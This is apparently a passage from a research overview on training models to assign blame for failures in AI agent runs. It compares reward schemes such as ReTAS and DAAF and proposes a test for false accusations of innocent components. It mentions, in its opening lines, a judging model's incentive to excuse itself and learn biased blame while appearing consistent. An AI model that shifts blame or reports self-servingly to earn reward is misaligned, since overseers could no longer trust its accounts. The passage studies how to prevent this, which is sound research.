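ReTAS reduces the incentive for either role to excuse itself because both roles earn the reward for the same verdict. But if the labels are biased, for example if the labels attribute errors to missing evidence even when the answering model also reasoned badly, both roles will learn the same bias and the model will look consistent.

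### Which remedies have evidence behind them

ReTAS has the most direct evidence, because Li and colleagues removed one part of the reward and measured how the verdicts changed. DAAF and the two methods without blame labels have found faults in real agent runs, but their tests don't show whether any component received more than its share of false accusations. The evidence for probability rewards comes from other tasks, such as the medical diagnoses that Puri and colleagues studied. Balanced training has worked for verifiers with two possible verdicts.

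The case for rewarding abstention, scoring each culprit separately and using the control for innocent components is based only on argument. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same failures, with a different reward for each copy, and give the copies equal numbers of faults from every component. The copies might be similarly accurate but differ in which component they falsely accuse.
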